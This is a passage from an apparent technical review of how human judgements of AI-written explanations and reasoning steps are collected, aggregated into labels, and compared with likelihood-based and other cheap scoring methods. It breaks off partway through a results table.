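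Suppose that a share θ of all potential judges would accept a given explanation. A model trained on single votes learns to estimate θ, while a model trained on majority labels learns to estimate the chance that at least two of three judges would accept the explanation, which is 3θ² − 2θ³ if they vote independently. This chance rises with θ, so both models should rank explanations in much the same order if they have enough data. The extra errors in single votes mostly make training less stable. Consistent with this, the spread between random seeds was smaller with majority labels in 11 of the 14 comparisons that the study reports, counting both scoring models and the validation sets.

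In preliminary experiments, training on majority labels gave better results than training on unanimous labels, even though the test labels used the unanimous standard. Wiegreffe and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that a unanimous rule would have put explanations with two yeses in the same class as those with none, and left only 702 acceptable examples for SNLI.

The last row of the table uses the second set of SNLI test judgements, which came from seven new workers. They were about as strict as the first group, unanimously accepting 171 explanations compared with 181. The majority-trained model's selection accuracy fell from 38.7% to 35.0%, but the task was also harder, because only 46.4% of the questions had a candidate that all three judges accepted, compared with 52.4% before. In both cases, the model found an acceptable candidate for about three-quarters of the questions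 that had one. However, both groups came from the same marketplace, and people with a very different background might have been harder to predict.

### Mistakes or differences of opinion

Researchers disagree about what a split vote means. Some hold that every item has a correct label and the minority has made a mistake. Others hold that people really do differ, and that a label that hides this misrepresents them. The CommonsenseQA vote counts cannot show which view is right, because with only three votes on each explanation, judges' mistakes and real disagreement would produce nearly the same counts. Suppose that 54% of the explanations are truly good, and that judges accept 80% of the good ones and 24% of the bad ones. This reproduces the four CommonsenseQA counts almost exactly. Now suppose instead that explanations are not simply good or bad, but differ in the share of judges who would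 accept them, and that these shares are spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%. This reproduces each count to within 0.2 percentage points.

Majority voting is the simplest way to remove mistakes, but it gives every judge equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates how reliable each judge is. For yes-or-no votes, it estimates how likely each judge is to say yes to an acceptable item and how likely they are to say yes to an unacceptable one. An algorithm usually starts from the majority labels, uses them to estimate these probabilities, recomputes the labels from the estimates, and repeats until the results stop changing.

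Suppose two judges who are each right 60% of the time accept an explanation, and a third who is right 90% of the time rejects it. If half of all explanations are acceptable, the odds that this one is acceptable are (0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25. That is a probability of 20%, so the model rates the explanation as probably unacceptable even though two of the three judges accepted it.

The Dawid–Skene model works well where a correct answer clearly exists. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares it with majority voting for sorting shop products into categories such as bread or beer. The model recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often in a test where some annotators were adversarial. Without those annotators, the advantage was still 3.0 to 3.5 points. It grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed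 members of a category more often than they wrongly included products, because majority voting can't correct an error that most annotators make in the same direction.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the same idea to comparisons between chatbot responses. They object that standard training treats a 3–2 vote exactly like a 5–0 vote. Their method first estimates each annotator's reliability with a Dawid–Skene model. It then adds up the votes for each response, weighted by reliability, to get a share *P* for one response and 1 − *P* for the other. The consistency of the vote is

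s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P),

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. Among equally reliable annotators, a 3–2 vote scores only 0.03. The pair's weight in training is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where the constant λ controls how steeply the weight rises with consistency. Since tanh(0) is 0, the weight never falls below one half. An evenly split pair therefore still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one, which is a mild correction given how much the method makes of disagreement. Huang and colleagues report that it outperformed widely used training methods. They also say that the "true" preference in their model is a statistical summary and need not be an objectively correct answer.

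A Dawid–Skene model attributes every split vote to judges' errors. A refinement called GLAD also accounts for how difficult each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the probability that a judge of ability α correctly labels an item of easiness β as 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). (This α is unrelated to Krippendorff's.) If β is close to zero, even a very able judge is right only about half the time, so a split vote on that item barely lowers the estimate of any judge's ability. GLAD still assumes that each item has a correct label.

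If that assumption is false, these models can badly misrepresent people's judgements. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to two datasets in which large groups of people had marked chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. Although people had often disagreed, the model assigned a probability above 99% to one label for 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. It did so because it estimated that judges recognise a safe conversation only 50–61% of the time, which is little better than chance. Kohli thinks that many of these judges simply had a different opinion, but notes that the comparison takes the full range of votes as its standard. Someone who believes that each conversation has a correct label would say that the model had worked as intended.

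*NUTMEG* (2025) offers a compromise by estimating a separate correct label for each group of annotators. This lets it distinguish a group that consistently disagrees from individuals who answer carelessly. In simulations, it recovered the labels of a minority group that supplied a quarter as much data as the majority. Its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as the share of spam rose from 0 to 25%. The simulations also confirmed that conventional models can underrate good annotators when groups disagree systematically. The method requires knowing each annotator's group and having enough votes from each group on the same items.

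The 2022 data would have suited a reliability model. The median SNLI judge completed about 128 forms with five explanations each, or more than 600 votes, which is plenty to estimate that judge's two error rates. Whether the model would have improved the labels depends on whether the SNLI judges who answered "no" more often were missing something or had higher standards.

### Keeping the disagreement in the labels

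One can also train on the share of judges who said yes instead of choosing a single answer. An explanation with two yeses out of three gets the soft label *y* = 2/3 in the usual cross-entropy loss. Because the loss is linear in *y*, this gives the same loss as treating the three votes as separate training examples and averaging their losses. A single random vote is a noisy version of the same label, which is another reason why Wiegreffe and colleagues lost so little by using one.

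Kohli tested soft labels on ChaosNLI, which has 100 human votes on how the two sentences in each of 3,113 pairs are related. Kohli trained one model on the most popular label for each pair and another on the full distribution of votes (the soft labels). The two models were about equally accurate at predicting the most popular label (76.9% and 77.8%, a difference that could easily be chance). But the soft-label model's uncertainty matched human disagreement much more closely, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.49 for the other model. The annotators weren't judging whether an explanation was good, so these results carry over to rationales only by analogy.

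Label smoothing is a free alternative that makes every label slightly uncertain, for example by changing a 1 to 0.9. Kohli tried five strengths, and the correlation never rose above 0.49. Smoothing applies the same uncertainty to every item, so it gives the model no information about which items are doubtful.

The number of votes needed depends on the purpose. Kohli drew smaller samples from the 100 votes and measured how much of the full benefit of soft labels remained.

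| Votes per item | Match to the distribution of votes | Recognising which items divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three votes per explanation, as in the 2022 study, would therefore be enough for a fair estimate of an explanation's popularity, but much less useful for finding the controversial ones. The figures may slightly overstate how well small samples work, since Kohli always used all 100 votes to decide when to stop training.

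Soft labels can also make a model look worse on a conventional test. If 62% of people choose a label and the model gives it a probability of 0.62, a test that treats the majority label as correct counts the model as underconfident. In Kohli's experiment, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on that test was 9.8 points with soft labels and 3.6 with majority labels. Soft labels were far better when the model was measured against the actual distribution of votes.

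Reward models trained on comparisons have not shown the same benefit. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), they score pairs that divided annotators about as decisively as pairs on which annotators agreed. This was true even of models trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. Part of the reason may be that preference datasets rarely have more than a few votes per pair, but the Bradley–Terry loss may also be a poor way to learn about disagreement. A yes-or-no scoring model can at least express disagreement as a probability near 0.5, although that could also mean that the model can't predict how people would judge the explanation.

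Another approach is to model each judge separately. The scoring model receives the judge's identity along with the text and predicts how that person will vote. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) evaluates such models on every pair of an item and a person, so a model gets no credit for predicting the majority's answer for someone who dissented. It also checks whether the predicted votes are as divided as the real ones, measuring disagreement as the fraction of votes that differ from the majority. If two of five people dissent, the disagreement is 0.4. A model like this could show each user the explanation that suits them, or let a developer choose which judges to follow. But it needs many votes from each person, so it can't be used for new users until they have voted enough. It also requires datasets that record who cast each vote, which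 ChaosNLI does not.

### More votes or more explanations

A fixed budget can buy three votes on each of 1,500 explanations or one vote on each of 4,500. For test sets, more items are better in theory. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, one vote per item gives a test set the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, error rate and budget by computer, and a single vote was consistently best.

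A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose each vote is correct with probability *q*. Noise in the labels shrinks the measured gap between the two classifiers to 2*q* − 1 times its true size. A majority of three votes is correct more often, which enlarges the measured gap by a factor of

1 + 2q(1 − q).

At *q* = 0.8 this is 1.32, and it never exceeds 1.5. Using the same votes on three times as many items leaves the gap unchanged but reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so the larger test set is better at every value of *q*. This result assumes that new items cost little, that errors in the votes don't systematically favour the worse classifier, and that the correct label is the one most people would give. It does not apply to the 2022 study's unanimous standard, because a single vote cannot show whether three people agree.

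Experiments on rating the outputs of competing systems support the same conclusion. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies with one rating per document to studies with two ratings per document on half as many documents. The system rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document.

The evidence on training data is less clear. Dorner and Hardt review several earlier experiments. Sheng and colleagues found in 2008 that some decision trees (simple models that classify by a series of tests) learn better from several votes per item if the votes are very noisy. Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that, at realistic levels of noise, fine-tuning a language model works better with more items than with more votes per item. The 2022 experiment did not test this directly, because both versions of the scoring model learned from the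 same 4,500 explanations. But training on single votes worked nearly as well as training on majority labels, at a third of the price. The money saved could have bought single votes on another 9,000 explanations, which would probably have helped more than extra votes on the same ones.

Besides collecting more votes, a project can pay for better labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels, priced at $1, with less accurate ones at $0.10, for fine-tuning models on five yes-or-no tasks. Buying only cheap labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, a mixture worked best from $256 to $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that. The prices were arbitrary, so the thresholds are only illustrative. Still, a small project may do well with crowdworkers, while a large one should pay for experts.

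The number of votes can vary from item to item. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide opinion. Models could predict from the text alone how much the ratings would vary, but only moderately well, and they often underestimated the disagreement on items where people took opposite sides. For majority labels, a simpler rule that needs no prediction is to collect two votes and ask for a third only if they differ, since a third vote cannot change the outcome when the first two agree. On the 2022 training data, this would have produced the same majority labels with 22% fewer votes for CommonsenseQA and 26% fewer for SNLI. However, it would have given up the unanimous and soft labels, so it makes sense only for someone who is sure they want the majority label. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges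 Worth?* (2026) makes the same general point, that the best way to allocate votes depends on what you want to learn from them.

### Experts who judge proofs

A proof is more likely to have one correct label than an explanation of where to find an auditorium. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains yes-or-no verdicts on 5,062 proofs that language models wrote for competition problems. The 13 judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They followed detailed guidelines on which omissions were acceptable, and they could decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted. About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Judges accepted 43% of all the proofs, so if the double-graded ones are typical, alpha is about 0.80, compared with 0.50 for the SNLI judges.

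From this agreement rate, Dekoninck and colleagues estimated how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability *p*, independently of the other, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This simplifies to 2p(1 − p) = 0.096, and the solution below one half is p ≈ 0.05. A judge would then misjudge about one proof in 20.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. When the project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements, most had arisen because one judge overlooked an error in the proof. Some errors are much harder to spot than others, so a second expert is more likely than average to miss an error that the first missed. When both miss it, they agree, and the calculation counts the pair as evidence of reliability. If the two judges' mistakes have a correlation of *r*, the equation becomes 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) = 0.096. A correlation of 0.25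 raises the estimated error rate to about 7%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 11%. The double-graded proofs can't show which value is right, because they record only whether the judges agreed.

After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also saw a list of possible problems in each proof, written by OpenAI's model o4-mini. Two judges who relied on the same list could easily have missed the same unlisted error. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant shift in human verdicts towards o4-mini's own, but that doesn't rule out shared oversights. The pilot phase, by contrast, probably raised the measured disagreement, because the guidelines weren't yet final. Judges double-graded about 35% of the roughly 300 pilot proofs, and these make up perhaps a fifth of all double-graded proofs.

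The calculation also assumes that judges are as likely to reject a good proof as to accept a bad one. If their only mistakes were accepting flawed proofs, the same figures would imply that judges accept about 8% of flawed proofs and that about 12% of the proofs labelled correct are flawed. Judges would still be wrong on about 5% of all proofs, but every mistake would be among the accepted proofs, which a scoring model learns to imitate.

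Dekoninck and colleagues list 90.4% as the human score in a comparison with AI judges. This benchmark is fair in one respect, because the AI judges also had to match one imperfect human verdict. But it measures agreement rather than accuracy. If each human verdict had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a judge who was never wrong would have scored about 95%. The researchers then trained a proof judge on these labels, and any kind of error that the experts consistently overlook would have counted as correct reasoning in its training data.

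## How the trained score compares with likelihood and other cheap scores

A language model assigns a probability to every text it writes, so a system could rank candidates by that probability without collecting any human judgements. This method is the likelihood baseline, and Wiegreffe and colleagues used it as the main competitor to their trained model. If an explanation consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ and *x* is the prompt, its log-likelihood is

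log P(t | x) = log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

The baseline shows the user the candidate with the highest sum, which is nearly always the greedy text. A sampled candidate had a higher likelihood for only seven of the 250 CommonsenseQA test questions and nine of the 250 SNLI ones.

Summing the log-probabilities of a text's tokens penalises length, because every token has a probability below 1 and so adds a negative number to the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give a sum of −6.9, and twenty tokens with a probability of 0.6 each give −10.2. The shorter text scores higher, although its tokens were harder to predict. Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the order, with −0.69 for the short text and −0.51 for the long one.

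A text can also be probable because it adds nothing to the prompt, which already contains the question and the answer. Words that repeat the prompt are easy to predict. For example, one CommonsenseQA question asks what a person's bladder is immediately after peeing, and the answer is "empty". GPT-3's greedy explanation was "After peeing, the bladder is empty." This is true and fluent, but it only restates the question and answer.

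### The results on the 2022 test sets

The table shows results for the larger scoring model, T0-3B, trained on majority labels. The oracle bound, which no selection method can exceed, is the share of questions with at least one acceptable candidate. The "explanation only" column is for a control described below.

| | Random choice | Likelihood | Explanation only | Trained model | Oracle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
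| **All three judges must accept** | | | | | |
| CommonsenseQA, selection accuracy | 30.6 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 59.9 | 82.0 |
| CommonsenseQA, average precision | 31.6 | 45.6 | 54.1 | 64.0 | 100 |
| SNLI, selection accuracy | 14.7 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 38.7 | 52.4 |
| SNLI, average precision | 14.4 | 32.7 | 30.6 | 47.6 | 100 |
| **Two of three are enough** | | | | | |
| CommonsenseQA, selection accuracy | 57.9 | 79.6 | 75.8 | 85.8 | 97.6 |
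| CommonsenseQA, average precision | 58.0 | 75.0 | 77.3 | 87.0 | 100 |
| SNLI, selection accuracy | 27.8 | 51.2 | 50.5 | 60.3 | 81.2 |
| SNLI, average precision | 27.6 | 47.5 | 45.2 | 64.7 | 100 |

(The first section gave slightly lower bounds, 79.5% and 51.2%, for the unanimous standard. The vote counts show that those figures cover all the questions, including the ones used for training, and not just the 250 test questions.)

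The trained model beat likelihood in every row. Under the unanimous standard, it closed 26% of the gap between likelihood and the oracle bound on CommonsenseQA, and 33% on SNLI. Under the majority standard, the figures were 34% and 30%. Even the version trained on single votes beat likelihood.

Likelihood is a respectable baseline, however. The trained model beat a random choice by 29 points on CommonsenseQA and 24 on SNLI, while likelihood alone beat a random choice by 21 and 17. Training on human labels therefore added roughly the last quarter of the improvement. Out of 250 questions, that is about 20 more with a unanimously accepted explanation on CommonsenseQA, and about 17 more on SNLI. Differences this small are imprecise, though they favour the trained model on both datasets and under both standards.

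The advantage in average precision is much larger, at 18 points on CommonsenseQA and 15 on SNLI. Selection accuracy compares only candidates for the same question, while average precision also compares explanations of different questions. Likelihood is poorly suited to comparisons across questions, because an explanation that needs rare words or a long sentence gets a low likelihood however good it is. The trained model learned from labels across the whole dataset, so a score of 0.8 means much the same for one question as for another. With the second group of SNLI judges, the trained model's lead in selection accuracy shrank to 3.4 points, while its lead in average precision grew to 21.

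### A control that reads only the explanation

The trained model could have learned to give well-written explanations high scores whether or not they fit the question. To test this, Wiegreffe and colleagues also trained models on the explanations without the questions and answers.

The explanation-only models did surprisingly well, achieving from about 50% to 70% of the full model's improvement over a random choice across the four unanimous rows of the table. On CommonsenseQA, the explanation-only version of T0-3B beat likelihood in average precision (54.1 against 45.6) but not in selection accuracy (47.3 against 52.0). The smaller T5-Large showed the same pattern. On SNLI, the explanation-only models did not beat likelihood on either measure.

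Much of what leads people to accept or reject an explanation is therefore visible in the explanation itself. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that grammar and factual accuracy affect these judgements. Such features help to separate good texts from bad ones across a dataset, which raises average precision. They help less in choosing among five candidates for one question, since all five have the same writer and subject.

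The control does not isolate surface features perfectly, because an explanation often reveals its question. The campus text about auditoriums mentions the setting, the single speaker and the answer, so a model could reconstruct most of the question from it. Reconstructing the question is harder on SNLI, where an explanation's quality depends on how two particular sentences relate, which may be why the control did relatively worse there in average precision. The full model's lead over the control, 17 points of average precision on SNLI and 10 on CommonsenseQA, must come from using the explanation together with its question.

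### What changed when the trained model overruled the greedy text

The trained model scored a sampled candidate higher than the greedy text for 156 of the 250 CommonsenseQA questions and 91 of the 250 SNLI questions. For these questions, Wiegreffe and colleagues had judges rate both explanations on several properties. The ratings run from −1 to 1. For a yes-or-no property, a rating of 0.5 means about three-quarters of the answers were yes.

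| | CommonsenseQA: greedy | CommonsenseQA: trained model's choice | SNLI: greedy | SNLI: trained model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds new information | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Supports the answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Is factually true | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Is grammatical | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Is acceptable overall | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The largest improvements are where likelihood is weakest. The trained model's choices restated the question less often and supported the answer better, but they were less grammatical and, on CommonsenseQA, slightly less accurate. Sampling introduces errors that greedy decoding avoids, such as the non-word "kilder" in one explanation about men in kilts. The people who supplied the training labels were told to ignore small errors, so the labels did little to teach the model to penalise them.

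The greedy explanations that the model rejected were mostly poor, with a mean acceptability of −0.5, compared with 0.0 for greedy explanations across all 250 SNLI questions.

Wiegreffe and colleagues print four examples where the two methods disagree, and in all four the trained model chose a longer explanation than likelihood did. In one, someone removes a shelf to make room for tall hardcovers, and the question is what the shelf was part of. The correct answer is a bookcase. Likelihood chose a muddled explanation that the bookcases themselves might need to be removed, and all three judges accepted it. The trained model chose an explanation that tall books need vertical space, so an upper shelf has to be removed. At least one judge rejected that explanation, so it counted as an error. Erratic judgements like this one probably account for part of the remaining gap to the oracle bound, and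 a better scoring model could not close that part.

In the comparison with crowd-written explanations, choosing with the trained model helped GPT-3 much more on CommonsenseQA than on SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the model replaced fewer explanations on SNLI, but this can't fully explain the difference. Counting only the explanations that changed, GPT-3's share of the judgements rose by about 39 points against ECQA and 7 against e-SNLI. The ratings fit their other suggestion better, that GPT-3's SNLI explanations were worse to begin with. Where the model replaced SNLI explanations, acceptability rose from −0.5 to 0.1, still below the average of 0.7 for e-SNLI's own explanations.

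### Confidence scores for chains of reasoning

The 2022 study did not report results for likelihood per token, which would have removed the penalty on length. Later work has tested this score on chains of reasoning, mostly in mathematics, where a candidate counts as good if its final answer is correct. This standard rejects chains with wrong answers that people might accept, and it passes flawed chains that end in the right answer.

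Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found that likelihood per token has the opposite bias and favours longer responses. It also gave high scores to responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had begun to repeat itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it raises the average. On a set of recent mathematics problems, choosing by likelihood per token stopped improving beyond 16 candidates, even though the researchers had first removed responses without a recognisable answer.

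Their alternative, self-certainty, uses the probabilities of all the tokens that the model could have written, and not only those it did write. With *V* tokens in the vocabulary and *n* positions in the response, it is

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of token *j* at position *i*. The score is zero if the model considers every token equally likely, and it rises as the probabilities become more concentrated. It showed almost no bias towards longer or shorter responses.

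Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty with the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a collection of competition problems. A single greedy response was correct 48.0% of the time, and the response with the highest self-certainty out of 64 was correct 56.7% of the time. But taking the most common final answer among the 64 was correct 63.4% of the time, and weighting the votes by self-certainty raised this only to 64.1%. Voting doesn't help with the 2022 task, because all five explanations of the auditorium question support the same answer.

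Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, went back to likelihood and added a second term. For a chain of reasoning *r* that ends in the answer *y*, their score is

log P(r | x) + log P(y | a, r, x),

where *a* is an instruction to state the final answer. The first term is the likelihood baseline. The second measures how sure the model is of its answer after reading its own reasoning.

They also compared this score with two trained reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) and LMUnit (72 billion). The table averages their published results over four models that wrote six candidates per problem. MATH500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH.

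| Method of choosing | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the reasoning, summed | 64.0 | 90.8 |
| Likelihood of the reasoning, per token | 64.5 | 90.8 |
| Probability of the model's own answer, given the reasoning | 62.4 | 91.1 |
| PiCSAR | 64.5 | 90.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (trained) | 65.0 | 90.5 |
| LMUnit (trained) | 65.7 | 91.6 |
| Oracle bound | 75.0 | 95.7 |

LMUnit did best on both datasets but closed only about 16% of the gap between summed likelihood and the oracle bound, roughly half as much as the 2022 model closed with a few thousand labels. Skywork-Reward-V2 did worse than plain likelihood on GSM8K. The comparison is somewhat unfair to trained scores in general, because these two reward models were trained on large collections of human preferences, with no labels for the reasoning they were scoring. The 2022 model was trained on explanations by the same writer, for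 the same kind of question, with labels from a similar group of judges.

Dividing by length made little difference on average. In mathematics, a length penalty can be useful because a model tends to keep generating text when it hasn't found the solution. On problems from AIME 2025, an American competition, one small reasoning model's wrong solutions averaged 15,761 tokens, compared with 5,651 for its correct ones. But among one-sentence explanations, the short ones often explain nothing, so the same penalty can favour the wrong candidate.

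Some of the PiCSAR figures should be read with caution. For one model, Leang and colleagues report that a length-normalised version of their score reached 89.7% on MATH500, above the oracle bound of 84.0%, which is impossible. Their voting results are also unusually low. With Llama-3.1-8B, voting among six candidates was less accurate than a single greedy response, whereas Kang and colleagues found voting far more accurate.

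### Asking the model whether it is right

A developer can also ask the model that wrote a response whether the response is correct, and use the probability it assigns to "True" as the score. This takes one more query per candidate. In the experiments by Leang and colleagues, how well this method worked depended heavily on the model. On MATH500 with six candidates, it did slightly better than PiCSAR for Gemma-2-9B (46.9% against 46.5%), but for Llama-3.1-8B its accuracy was only 47.7%, below that of greedy decoding.

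*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares this kind of self-check with likelihood on two multiple-choice tasks and concludes that the self-check is not a general-purpose measure of confidence. How well it works depends on the model's family, training and size. Summed likelihood requires no additional query, so there are fewer situations in which the self-check is worth running.

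Leang and colleagues report the self-check and self-certainty for three of the models they tested with LMUnit, a trained score. LMUnit was more accurate than either in all six combinations of model and dataset, though its lead ranged from almost nothing to 4.5 points.

### The probability of the right answer

If the correct answer is known, a rationale can be scored by how much it helps a model reach that answer. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses this score as a training reward. It appends the reference answer to a model's reasoning and averages the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. It then subtracts the same average computed without the reasoning, and replaces a negative result with zero.

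In an invented example, a model gives "university campus" an average probability of 0.3 when it sees only the auditorium question, 0.35 after the lecture text and 0.9 after the campus text. The rewards are the increases over 0.3, or 0.05 and 0.6, so the better explanation gets the higher reward without any human judgement.

Yu and colleagues average the probabilities because multiplying them makes the reward too sensitive to a single token. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but only moves the average from 0.54 to 0.55. A low probability for one token may just mean that the model would have used a synonym.

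Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, averaged 53.6% on seven tests of mathematical and general reasoning after training with this reward. General Reasoner, which started from the same model but took its rewards from a model trained to check answers, averaged 52.0%. The two systems trained on different selections of questions, so the difference of 1.6 points may not be due to the reward. Still, a trained checker had no visible advantage for questions with short, known answers. General Reasoner's checker had learned from another language model's verdicts, not from human judgements.

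The probability of a long answer is often too small to serve as a reward. Even if a model gives every token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of this reward on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers and two sets of tasks with long ones, including proofs. Only the logarithm of the probability worked well in every setting, since it turns 10⁻⁶⁰ into a manageable −139.

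On the long answers, however, the models soon learned to write almost no reasoning before answering. They performed about as well as models trained to produce the reference answer directly, and measures to keep the reasoning long made performance worse. The reward helped the models learn the answers but did not improve their rationales.

This kind of score would also have failed on the 2022 task. GPT-3 had the correct answer when it wrote each explanation, and stating an answer outright makes it highly probable. The explanation "The answer is university campus" would have earned nearly the maximum score. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem because their model writes its reasoning before it is given the reference answer.

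### Scoring plausibility without human labels

Testing whether a rationale implies the model's answer requires neither the writing model's probabilities nor a known correct answer. *ZARA* (Chen, Yen and colleagues, 2023) builds such a test from three existing models that classify whether one sentence follows from another, the same task as SNLI. For a commonsense question, it turns the rationale into a premise that begins with "Because" and the writing model's answer into a hypothesis such as "The answer of the question … is state park". The plausibility score is the three models' average probability that the hypothesis follows from the premise.

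Other tasks need other templates. When the task is to pick out the nonsensical sentence in a pair, a good rationale should contradict that sentence, so the score is the probability of a contradiction. For example, "You can't drive a computer" contradicts a sentence about driving a computer to the gas station.

Chen and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 350 rationales for each of four tasks. Human ratings generally rose with the score, most clearly on the tasks involving nonsensical sentences and offensive posts. On e-SNLI, human ratings varied widely even among the top-scoring quarter of rationales. The three models may have relied on superficial patterns from their training data, which came from a very similar task.

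The scores were good enough to select training data. ZARA trains a small model on 48 examples to produce an answer and a rationale together, uses it to generate more of these pairs for new questions, and then trains it again on the original examples plus the new ones with high plausibility scores. With a model of about three billion parameters, this raised accuracy by 2.1 to 4.7 points on the four tasks, but the smallest model's accuracy on commonsense questions fell by 1.9 points.

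The method works because plausible rationales usually accompany correct answers. On the commonsense questions, 77.2% of the answers with a plausible rationale were correct, compared with 47.6% of the others. This connection could not have helped in the 2022 study, where every explanation supported the listed answer. An entailment test would also have the same weakness there as the probability of the right answer, because a rationale that merely asserts the answer also implies it. Chen and colleagues did not compare their score with likelihood or with a model trained on human judgements, but they suggest training such a model as future work.

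### A strong model as an untrained judge

The most obvious alternative today is to ask a capable language model whether the explanation is acceptable. *XAI-Arena* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which such judgements correlated moderately to strongly with people's on a range of subjective tasks. The results depended on the prompt's wording and on which model did the judging.

Evidence on explanations is thinner and less favourable. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) had language models judge two kinds of explanation for a classifier's decisions. One came from LIME, a method that estimates which parts of the input mattered most, and the other pointed to similar examples. Like people, the models rated both kinds above no explanation. But their judgements differed significantly from people's on most measures, and the study concluded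 that the models could not yet fully replace human judges. This result may not carry over to the auditorium texts, because today's models are far more capable than those of early 2025 and a free-text rationale is probably easier for a language model to judge than LIME's output.

Neither study compares an untrained judge with a model trained on people's judgements of the same explanations. The trained score outperformed likelihood on short explanations, but these studies don't show whether it would outperform a strong current model. A team can settle this for its own texts before paying for training data, by first running the untrained judge on the few hundred judgements it needs for a test set anyway.

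## Judging reasoning steps and whole proofs

If a person rejects a twenty-step solution without explaining why, a scoring model has to infer which step was wrong. Checking the final answer takes less work, but a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to check. Researchers have therefore asked people to judge single steps and experts to judge whole proofs.

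### The first major mistake

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, collected step labels for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step, if any, with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. Steps before the marked one received the label "correct", and the marked step and all later steps received the label "incorrect".

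In one problem, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He sells 20, 15, 12 and 18 crates, 65 in total, so he misses his target by 55. The table shows one model's solution, lightly paraphrased, with two sets of labels. The first set comes from an annotator's mark on step 2, and the second is what a check of the final answer would give.

| Step | First-mistake label | Final-answer label |
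|---|---|---|
| 1. Start with 120 and subtract 20, 15, 12 and 18 | Correct | Correct |
| 2. 120 − 55 = 65 | Incorrect | Correct |
| 3. He sold only 65, so he was off by 120 − 65 = 55 | Incorrect | Correct |
| 4. Final answer: 55 | Incorrect | Correct |

In step 2, the model subtracts 55, but the four sales add up to 65. Step 3 is true on its own, but it gets the label "incorrect" because the label describes the whole solution up to that point.

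Marking the first mistake therefore labels every step. Judgements of 1,560 solutions to 530 problems produced 9,856 step labels this way, or about six per solution. These labels contain less information than the same number of independent judgements would, because the position of the first mistake determines every label in a solution. A six-step solution has only seven possible label sequences, whereas six independent judgements would allow 64.

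Uesato and colleagues chose problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and took three solutions to each. They tested 91 candidate annotators, admitted 21, and later discarded the work of four who agreed too little with the others. The rest agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, but this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had used the same solutions to decide whose work to discard.

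Agreement was much weaker on solutions that reached the right answer. Two annotators gave the same verdict on the reasoning 87% of the time, but most of these solutions were sound, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Krippendorff's alpha does, was only 0.34. People were therefore least reliable at spotting faulty reasoning behind a right answer, which a final-answer check also misses.

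The researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, a scoring model that judges each step. For comparison, they trained another scoring model on final-answer labels, which need no annotators. They then used both scoring models to help choose among 96 solutions per problem, written by a model trained on human-written solutions.

| Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
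|---|---|---|
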